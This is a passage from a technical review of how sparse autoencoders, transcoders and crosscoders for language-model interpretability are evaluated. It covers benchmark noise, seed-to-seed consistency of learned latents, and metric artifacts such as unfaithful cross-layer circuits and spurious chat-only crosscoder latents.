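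Marks sees more promise in using SAEs to remove an unwanted signal when no labelled data isolates it. In the original version of SCR, a person read what the latents responded to and deleted the ones about gender, without any gender labels. SAEBench's automated version picks the latents with a classifier trained on gender labels. This takes less work, and Karvonen and colleagues checked that the selected latents matched the concept, but with those labels there are simpler ways to remove the bias. The automated version therefore doesn't test SAEs without labels, where they had an advantage. Even the original biography task was easier than it looked, since Marks notes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well.

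Both teams found SAEs more useful for finding mistakes in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, because only their harmless examples contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation latent distinguished AI-written text from human text, because the AI text usually ended in a full stop. They later got the same result by running ordinary logistic regression over a large body of text, but reading the latents was quicker. None of SAEBench's tasks measures how much time a dictionary saves in this kind of search.

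## How much of a ranking is noise?

Two metrics can rank the same dictionaries differently even when they measure the same thing, because most scores change a little when someone repeats the measurement. Some of the disagreements described so far may be nothing more than this. The changes come from four places:

- the random seed of the evaluation, which affects details such as how a test divides its texts between training and testing
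- the sample of latents or datasets that the score averages over
- the random seed of the training run, since the same recipe gives a somewhat different dictionary each time
- settings that researchers choose, such as how many latents a classifier can use

### Rerunning the same test

Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation seed. Any variation in the scores therefore comes from the test itself.

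| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (113 datasets), 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing (5 datasets), 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
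| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The percentages make probing look a bit steadier than it is, because even a useless dictionary gets fairly high accuracy. In another of Chanin's experiments, an SAE with random weights scored 0.745 on sae-probes, against 0.881 for the trained SAE it imitated. Probing's noise of 0.002 is still small compared with that gap of 0.136, while TPP's noise at 50 deletions is almost a quarter of its score.

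RAVEL's combined score varies much less between runs than its two parts do. The rate of successful changes varies by 0.019 and the rate of preserved facts by 0.018, but their average varies by only 0.001. If the two parts varied independently, the average would vary by about 0.013. So in runs where the edits change the target more often, they must also damage the other facts more, and the two effects almost cancel. Ranking by either part alone is therefore much noisier.

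### The smallest difference worth trusting

The last column of the table gives the smallest gap between two dictionaries' scores that a researcher can trust after running the test once on each. If a test's score has a standard deviation of σ, the gap between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2·σ, because both scores contribute noise. If researchers knew σ exactly, two equally good dictionaries should differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, in 95% of comparisons.

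Chanin had to estimate the standard deviation from five runs, and an estimate from so few runs can easily be too low. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the matching value from Student's t-distribution:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

where s is the estimated standard deviation.

For TPP with 50 deletions, s is 0.021, so the smallest reliable difference between single runs of two dictionaries is 0.083. The dictionary scored 0.094, so another would have to score at least 0.177 or at most 0.011 to be reliably distinguished from it. With ten deletions, the smallest reliable difference is about 0.039 and the dictionary scored 0.025, so another would need a negative score to be reliably worse.

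A smaller gap still carries some information. If one dictionary is truly better by one standard deviation, a single run of each will rank them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Rankings of more designs need more caution, because seven equally good designs form 21 pairs, about one of which would pass the 95% threshold by chance.

Averaging several runs helps. With S runs of each dictionary, the formula becomes

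smallest reliable difference = t × s × √(2/S)

where t also shrinks as S grows. This gives about 2.3 s for three runs and 1.5 s for five. (Chanin's text gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which are lower than the formula allows.) Five runs of each dictionary would reduce the TPP threshold from 0.083 to about 0.031.

These thresholds come from one SAE. Chanin repeated the measurement on three others, including SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the noise was usually within a factor of two of the first SAE's. SCR with 500 deletions was worse, with a standard deviation of 27% of the score on GPT-2 small. The thresholds also leave out the other three sources of variation.

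### Different latents, different datasets

When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents in every run of the explanation test, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on the 65,000-latent SAE, so most of the noise there came from the choice of latents. On the other three SAEs the drop was smaller or absent. Fixing the latents also doesn't help much when comparing two dictionaries, because latent 500 in one doesn't correspond to latent 500 in the other.

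Rerunning a probing test on the same datasets doesn't show how much the choice of datasets matters. Chanin's results for two Gemma Scope dictionaries suggest that it matters quite a lot. On the five datasets of the original probing test, with one latent, the 16,000-latent dictionary scored 0.756 and the 65,000-latent dictionary scored 0.722. That gap is well beyond the noise, since both figures are averages of five runs. On the 113 datasets of sae-probes, both dictionaries scored 0.763. The two tests also train their classifiers differently, which could explain some of the change.

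### Training the same dictionary again

Scores can vary more between two training runs of the same recipe than between two runs of the same test. To measure this, Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka variants mentioned earlier three times, with different seeds. The variants differ only in their number of nested sizes, which makes this a typical comparison for a researcher tuning a design.

Chanin scored each of the 12 dictionaries at nine points during training and split the variation in every metric into three parts:

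| Metric | Due to the variant | Due to the training seed | Due to the point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, combined | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated explanation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 20 latents deleted | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| Sparse probing (5 datasets), 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

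In simulations with pure noise, the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation less than once in 1,000 trials. Only 7 of the 34 metrics exceeded that threshold. Three of them are squared error, explained variance and the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, which measure nearly the same thing. The other four are the share of latents that ever fire, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score.

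The split slightly penalizes metrics that improve steadily, because it counts real progress during training as variation within a run. Another 12 metrics showed weaker signs of a difference between variants, so 20% is a strict threshold and doesn't prove the other metrics are useless.

The training seed matters most for one-latent probing on the original five datasets, probably because the score depends on whether a run happened to produce a single latent for each of a few concepts. Averages over 1,000 latents or 113 datasets depend less on any one latent.

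For nine of the 34 metrics, the best variant was different in each of the three seeds. These include the usual versions of SCR and TPP with ten deletions, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen a winner on them mostly by luck. If the winner were random for every metric, about 13 of the 34 would have three different winners, so nine is no more than chance would produce. Chanin makes a similar point.

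Each of nine other metrics, most of which measure reconstruction, had the same winner in all three seeds. Drawing one nested size per step always gave the best reconstruction, while drawing two always gave the best result on sae-probes with five latents. This conflict is small and rests on three seeds, but it may be real, in which case more careful measurement would not remove it.

### One latent or ten, ten deletions or a hundred

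Chanin also found that sparse probing can rank the same dictionaries differently depending on how many latents the probe uses. On the four Matryoshka variants, the one-latent and ten-latent rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.4. With only four items, 9 of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so unrelated rankings would often disagree this much. The one-latent rankings also differed across training seeds, with an average correlation of −0.33, so their disagreement with the ten-latent rankings is only weak evidence that the number of latents matters.

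The number of deleted latents in SCR has a much clearer effect. Here are the averages over five runs for the same two Gemma Scope dictionaries:

| Latents deleted | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Lead of the smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | +0.113 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | +0.100 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | +0.061 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | −0.017 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | −0.049 |

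The smaller dictionary's lead is more than three times the smallest reliable difference with ten deletions, but it disappears with 100 or more. Repeating the test wouldn't remove this effect, because it comes from the number of deletions and not from chance. A paper that reports only one setting can therefore make either dictionary look at least as good as the other.

### Scores that fall during training

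A score that measures quality should normally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin checked this with the four deliberately different SAEs described earlier, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, each trained for 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, probing, explanation scores and RAVEL's combined score all rose, but SCR and TPP often fell.

During training, TPP rose for all four SAEs with ten or fewer deletions and fell for all four with 50 or more. For the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 50, the SCR score with ten deletions fell by 0.065 per billion tokens. That adds up to a drop of about 0.09 after the first 100 million tokens, roughly three times the smallest reliable difference. SCR also fell at every setting for the other BatchTopK SAE. For the Matryoshka SAEs, it fell consistently only with 50 or more deletions.

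Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the metrics are flawed, since they would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. One possible objection is that longer training could make some properties of a dictionary worse. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens and found that those trained on less data often had less absorption. If a growing number of specific latents take over parts of a concept, deleting a fixed number of latents would remove less of the concept, so a falling SCR score would be partly correct.

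The objection is weaker for TPP, because whether its score rises or falls with training depends on the number of deletions. The same training can't make a dictionary both better and worse at isolating a class, so at least some TPP settings must be misleading. TPP is also most repeatable at 500 deletions, where its score falls for every SAE, so low noise doesn't make a metric valid.

Ghosh and colleagues found that most SAEBench scores moved up and down as they added data, with no steady trend. Some of this variation is probably noise. In one of their ReLU settings, the explanation score was 0.703, 0.704, 0.715 and 0.712 at the four amounts of data. These scores span 0.012, which is below Chanin's threshold of 0.016.

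The choice of training data had a more systematic effect. Training on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible, instead of on a random sample, gave higher explanation scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. Two dictionaries of the same design can therefore rank in opposite orders on these two metrics because their training activations were sampled differently.

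### Do two runs learn the same latents?

Two dictionaries can have similar scores and still contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the two dictionaries' latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

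SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents per SAE, but only 30% on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Training more SAEs slowly increased the fraction of latents found in at least one other SAE. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had an explanation score of 0.865, while its closest partner in the other dictionary fired on fragments of longer words. Latents that appeared in more dictionaries had higher explanation scores on average. But a latent with a good explanation score may not appear in another training run, and any single run probably misses many describable latents.

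Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. They add that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Researchers who use only that collection can't tell how much its latents depend on the seed.

### Stable latents and shared spaces

The later *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a less pessimistic picture. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a similar direction. On average a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

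The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, on a different model and with a smaller dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

The stable latents contributed most to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. They fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, against 0.18% for unstable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, and removing the unstable ones still did much less harm to both. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, against 11.3% for stable latents.

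The directions of the unstable latents lay mostly in a smaller region of the activation space, and that region was similar from run to run. The runs seem to represent the same region with different sets of directions. They would therefore fail a test that looks for matching latents but agree on a test that compares the regions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from latents that appeared in many runs. After a little more training, these dictionaries reconstructed about as well as ordinary ones and were competitive on SAEBench, so a more reproducible dictionary doesn't have to be worse on the other metrics.

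### Should consistency be a metric too?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure consistency between training runs as a matter of course. Their score pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs:

consistency = average over matched pairs of |cosine similarity between the two directions|

Two identical dictionaries have a consistency score of 1, even if their latents are in a different order. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80, which is optimistic because the researchers tried several settings for each design and kept the most consistent one. Common latents were more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.964 for the most frequent group and 0.514 for the rarest.

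Consistency between runs can also understate or overstate how well dictionaries recover the true features. In one artificial test, SAEs had twice as many latents as there were true features. The dictionaries matched the true directions at 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because different runs used their spare latents differently. Runs could also agree on the same wrong latents. This probably happens when an SAE's L0 is too low, since the data pushes every run toward the same blended latents.

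Consistency might help settle disagreements between metrics, but researchers also disagree about which SAE designs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues averaged similarities and tuned each design for consistency, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted latents above a cutoff. The two groups also used different models.

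The similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds also depends heavily on the amount of training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a tiny transformer built for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between TopK dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for over 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. Random dictionaries would score about 0.30 on this measure, because when a dictionary has enough directions, at least one will be somewhat similar to any given latent. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between dictionaries is within 1.5% of the random level.

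Ghosh and colleagues saw the same gap in language models. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as one trained on 500 million. But by Paulo and Belrose's definition, they shared only 2% of their latents with the 500-million-token dictionary, and those trained on 50 million tokens shared 29%. Even these percentages may be inflated, because the runs may have started from the same weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list from their ReLU dictionaries have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be an odd coincidence otherwise.

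This could explain why reconstruction scores barely change from one seed to the next. Many different dictionaries reconstruct about equally well, so a steady score is little evidence that the same latents would appear in another run.

### Training for consistency

One possible cause of inconsistency is the encoder, which must estimate the active latents in a single step. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConSDL, a method without an encoder. ConSDL searches for the best few latents separately for each input, then adjusts their strengths without the sparsity penalty and updates the directions. It also penalizes latents that fire together if they point in nearly the same direction.

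Across two vision models and two small language models, ConSDL's directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between seeds. The headline gains in similarity, 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for activations, are relative to the average of six SAE designs. Compared with the best of the six on each measure, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%. Probing scores were close to those of the best SAEs, and reconstruction was similar.

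Their experiments also show how a consistency score can be misleading. On the image model CLIP, leaving out the penalty on similar latents raised consistency from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also increased the number of near-duplicate latents from one to 5,564. Duplicates are easy to match, so they can make a dictionary look more reproducible. A consistency score should therefore be reported with a count of duplicates.

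ConSDL takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on models with 768-dimensional activations. It is unknown whether it would improve consistency in a model like Llama 3 8B, where the problem is worst.

### Running a sound comparison

A sound comparison of two designs starts with several training runs of each, preferably at least three, because rerunning the evaluation can't show how much the result depends on the training seed. Both designs should be trained on the same amount of data, sampled in the same way. Training both at several L0 values, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend, also helps show whether a lead is due to chance. If two designs were equally good and the runs were independent, the same design would lead at all six of six L0 values in only about 1 in 32 comparisons.

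The compute needed is manageable for small models. Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs took about three hours each to train on one H100 GPU, so training 36 SAEs (two designs, six L0 values and three seeds) would take about 108 GPU-hours, plus time for the evaluations.

Researchers should report SCR, TPP and probing results for several numbers of latents, with the smallest reliable difference next to each score. They can calculate that difference from their own SAEs, since noise varies between models. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of latents that never fire, the share of duplicates and stability across seeds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that consistency between runs should be a standard measure alongside reconstruction.

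Larger differences need fewer of these checks. Matryoshka's lead of 30 to 40% on absorption is large, and Jin and colleagues found a similar advantage over BatchTopK with five training runs of each design. A difference of 0.01 in explanation score between two versions of one design needs all of the checks, and may still be too small to measure.

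## Do transcoders, crosscoders and sparse autoencoders keep their order across metrics?

Most of the comparisons so far were between SAEs, which are all trained to reconstruct a single activation. Other sparse dictionaries are trained for different tasks, so the same score can mean something different for them than for SAEs, and extra training runs can't fix this.

### What each method predicts

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's activation separately. We write x for the MLP's input and y for its output.

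| Method | Takes in | Must produce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP outputs | y | y |
| Transcoder | x | y |
| Skip transcoder | x | y, with help from a linear path |
| Cross-layer transcoder | x at one layer | y at that layer and at later layers |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or models | The same activations |

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in later layers. This is harder with SAEs, because a latent's effect through the MLP depends on the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the direct connections between latents are fixed weights once the attention pattern is held constant.

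An SAE trained on an MLP's output receives that output as its input and only has to find a sparse code for it, while a transcoder has to compute the output from the MLP's input. An SAE with a 5% error therefore shows that a sparse sum can nearly reproduce the MLP's output, while a transcoder with a 5% error shows that a sparse set of detectors can nearly compute that output from the MLP's input. The transcoder's task is harder, so the same error is a stronger result for a transcoder. If the SAE was trained on some other activation, the two errors don't have the same target.

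*DifFRACT* (2026) at least removes the difference in targets by comparing transcoders with SAEs on the MLP outputs of an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. The comparison covers three depths in both the image and text parts of the model. In all six cases, the transcoders reconstructed these outputs about as well as the SAEs at the same L0, or modestly better.

The results in language models were less consistent. The 2024 transcoder paper found transcoders at least on par with SAEs on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but in Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release they did worse than SAEs on MLP outputs.

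A skip transcoder adds a linear path from the input straight to the output:

ŷ = D·z + W·x + c

Suppose an MLP halves its input and also adds a fixed vector whenever the text mentions dogs. One latent can add that vector, but the halving affects every coordinate of every input. A plain transcoder would need many latents to reproduce the halving, while the matrix W can do it alone.

W's contribution does not count toward L0 and does not have to be described in words. An SAE can't have the same advantage, because W could copy y and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct.

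### Explanation scores and damage to the model

The main comparison comes from Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They trained all three methods on the MLPs of Pythia-160M, and only SAEs and skip transcoders on three larger models. Every dictionary used TopK and was trained on 8 billion tokens. Guessing would score 50% on the detection metric below, because half of the test snippets activate the latent. The loss columns show how much worse the model predicts text with the dictionary in place.

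| Model and L0 | Detection: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
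| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Plain transcoders get higher explanation scores than SAEs but increase the model's loss more. Skip transcoders do better than SAEs on both measures. Paulo and colleagues also compared dictionaries of about 33,000, 66,000 and 131,000 latents, and skip transcoders were ahead on both measures at every size.

The explanation gaps of 4 to 14 points are far too large to be the kind of noise that Chanin measured. The loss figures are less reliable, because a plain transcoder's loss rose when L0 increased from 32 to 64. It should have fallen, so at least one of those runs may have gone badly. A layer-by-layer comparison on Pythia-160M still supports the general order, with plain transcoders degrading the model more than SAEs in five of six layers and equally in the other.

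The Gemma comparison has a different weakness in that its SAEs may have trained poorly. In the four Gemma layers that Paulo and colleagues list, the skip transcoders explained 67 to 82% of the variance in the MLP output, but the SAEs explained only 17 to 22%. That is very low for a network that receives the MLP output as its input, and the Pythia SAEs explained at least 76%. If the Gemma SAEs did train poorly, the skip transcoder's lead on loss would look bigger than it is.

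Explanation scores have the weaknesses described earlier, but the transcoders' lead is more convincing because their descriptions stayed accurate down to weaker activations, where it usually becomes clear if a latent mixes concepts.

Neither skip transcoders nor SAEs consistently won on sparse probing. Skip transcoders beat SAEs in five of six layers on Pythia-160M, but SAEs won in all three Gemma layers where both were scored. Paulo and colleagues doubt that the test suits transcoders, because a transcoder needs only the concepts that help predict the MLP's output, while an SAE should preserve whatever information the activation holds. They were surprised that transcoders did as well as they did. SAEBench's unlearning and concept-removal tests need latents that contain all the information at a token, and Paulo and colleagues could not adapt them to transcoders, so they did not compare the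 two on editing.

Weighting can also reverse the order of binary and ordinary skip transcoders. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, forced every latent to be either 0 or 1 so that weak activations couldn't carry a second meaning. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary version's explanation scores were equal or better on a plain average, but often worse when latents were weighted by how often they fired. Some of its latents fired on over half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, and the unclear information had apparently moved into them. The binary version also damaged the model's predictions more.

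### A language model with known parts

These scores don't show which method finds the directions that the model uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model in which those directions are known. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest stay active on any token. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, one per active neuron, and a good dictionary should contain those vectors.

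The neurons are also interpretable. They scored 0.866 on automated explanation, against 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

The researchers trained SAEs and transcoders with 8,192 latents on the middle layer and measured

direction match = average over true vectors of the highest cosine similarity with any latent's direction

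This is more lenient than Chanin's version because one latent can match several neurons. The activations have 256 coordinates, so 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24.

| Setting | Error: SAE | Error: transcoder | Match: SAE | Match: transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
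| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder scores best on every measure in every setting, and results vary very little across three seeds. But its directions are usually far from the true ones, with a typical cosine of 0.71, or an angle of about 45 degrees. The SAE's typical angle is about 62 degrees.

Reconstruction is a good guide to quality here. Ranking the ten dictionaries by reconstruction error and by direction match puts 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order, a Kendall's tau of 0.87. Matryoshka training does badly on both measures, although it recovered the true features best on SynthSAEBench. This is probably because most of SynthSAEBench's features belong to hierarchies, which Matryoshka's nested groups preserve, while the sparse model's design doesn't give its neurons a hierarchy.

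Korznikov and colleagues argue that the task ought to favour the SAE, because its input is the same output it has to reconstruct, that output is a sparse sum, and the SAE could learn the correct dictionary. They think the SAE instead learns directions that are convenient for reconstruction, while the transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does.

The SAE's advantage is smaller than this suggests. Even with the correct dictionary, it would have to work out which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors produced y, using only one linear step and a cutoff. The transcoder reads x, from which the MLP's own neurons pick out the active set with a linear step and a cutoff, so in the main setting it could copy the MLP completely. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the transcoder also won with 4 or 16 active latents and with other activation rules, where an exact copy is impossible. But those versions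 are still very close in form to the MLP.

The result probably carries over to models with similarly sparse MLPs. It is less certain to carry over to ordinary models, whose neurons are mostly active to some degree and often respond to several unrelated things. The test also covers only one layer of a model trained only on children's stories.

### Do transcoders beat plain neurons?

Ordinary MLPs also have neurons with readable weights, although nobody knows whether these are the right units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) returns to the question, following the 2025 comparison that Shabalin had also worked on. It keeps only the few dozen strongest neuron activations on each token, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate latents, and compares this ready-made dictionary with published transcoders.

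Several of the transcoders come from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs, crosscoders, and transcoders with and without the skip path, at matching sizes and L0 values. It also has extra random seeds for some dictionaries, which earlier work on Gemma Scope lacked.

| Test | Better dictionary |
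|---|---|
| Variance explained in the MLP's output | Transcoders |
| Preserving the model's predictions (KL divergence) | Neurons, after training a linear correction |
| Sparse probing with one latent, 113 datasets | Neurons on all eight models (0.854 against 0.832 on Gemma 3 4B) |
| Finding latents for two-word phrases | Transcoders |
| Telling two latents apart by their strongest examples | About equal |
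| Telling two latents apart across all activation strengths | Transcoders |

The neurons' win on KL divergence depended on the linear correction, without which they did badly on both reconstruction and predictions. The correction was trained partly on KL divergence, the same measure used in the comparison. End-to-end fine-tuning might have improved the transcoders as well.

The phrase test, which uses 1,500 word pairs such as "social security", shows that sparse probing can miss a large difference between neurons and transcoder latents. On Gemma 3 4B, classifiers using eight neurons scored 0.98 to 0.99, almost as high as those using eight transcoder latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski then took the best single latent or neuron for each phrase and checked whether the example that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with the transcoder and for none with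 the neurons.

On Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder and a Matryoshka transcoder also had similar probing scores, but the plain one passed this check on 2.6% of phrases and the Matryoshka one on 21.7%. So a dictionary can score high on probing without having a latent for the concept.

Many transcoder latents were near-copies of neurons, meaning that their input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, about two thirds of the way through each model, these latents made up 6 to 37% of the dictionary but 58 to 83% of its activity. They were nearly the only latents whose local effect resembled the MLP's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder and the near-copies alone each scored about 0.3, while all the other latents together scored 0.05.

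The near-copies of neurons were also more reproducible. Two transcoders with about 32,000 latents each, trained from different seeds, shared 9,800 latents, and 7,600 of those were near-copies. Increasing the size to a million latents raised the number shared to only 22,000.

This fits the result from the sparse model, where transcoders also moved toward the neurons' directions. It weakens the idea that a wider transcoder keeps finding more of the model's real features. But the phrase latents show that transcoders add something neurons lack, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents those phrases as separate features.

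### Perfect reconstruction of the wrong steps

Cross-layer transcoders let one latent write to many later layers, which makes the traced circuits shorter. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example in which this goes wrong, using a hand-built two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them.

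Ordinary per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder both reconstructed the network perfectly, so reconstruction ranks them equally. But only the ordinary transcoders follow the network's real steps. The cross-layer transcoder never used a latent in the second layer. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, skipping the intermediate step.

The sparsity rule encourages this because it penalizes an extra output from an active latent little or not at all, but penalizes a new latent in a later layer much more. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer version often had an L0 more than three times that of later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had a similar L0 in every layer. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits.

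### Concepts that seem to belong to one model

Researchers also use crosscoders to find what changes when a base model, which only continues text, is trained into a chat model. The two models share one set of latents, but each latent has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. If a latent's base direction shrinks to zero, the latent appears to represent a concept that exists only in the chat model.

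Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the usual training penalty creates many false cases. The penalty is

λ × sum over latents of z × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

A crosscoder can go wrong by shrinking weak concepts to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty weight λ is 0.4. The crosscoder minimises squared error plus the penalty, so it reduces each strength by λ/2, or 0.2, and stops at zero. The chat strength becomes 0.8 and the base strength becomes 0, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model.

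The penalty is also the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, a shared latent adds λ × (1 + 1) to the loss. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together add the same amount and reconstruct equally well. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so the separate pair would count as two towards that limit and the shared latent as one. BatchTopK also puts no direct penalty on the length of a direction.

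To detect false cases, Minder and colleagues use a test called Latent Scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model, and compare:

ratio = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They then repeat the calculation separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it failed to reconstruct. If the concept appears in the part it failed to reconstruct, the penalty probably shrank it away. If it appears in the reconstruction, other base latents are representing it.

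The researchers trained a standard crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, both at an L0 of 100. Judged by the length of the directions, the standard crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, considerably more than the BatchTopK one. Most of these failed the test of whether they were genuinely chat-only, while most of BatchTopK's passed. When the researchers took the 3,176 latents from each crosscoder that looked most chat-specific, BatchTopK had more genuine ones at every threshold. The standard crosscoder therefore ranks higher by apparent chat-only latents, and BatchTopK ranks higher by confirmed ones.

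Latent Scaling is the researchers' own test, so they also checked it against the models' behaviour. They added groups of chat latents to the base model's activation, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how close its predictions came to the real chat model's. Adding all the latents closed the same share of the gap to the real chat model for both crosscoders, 78% over the first nine response tokens they measured and 59% over full responses, so the two rank equally on this overall effect.

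The difference appeared when they added only half of the 3,176 latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific by direction length closed 50% of the gap in those early tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, Latent Scaling picked out the latents that mattered, but direction length did not. The latents selected by Latent Scaling closed almost as much of the gap as those from the BatchTopK crosscoder.

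Explanation scores followed a similar pattern. In the standard crosscoder, the latents that failed the test most badly were also harder to describe, while the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents were about equally easy to describe regardless of their test results. The genuine latents include some for harmful requests and for false statements by the user.

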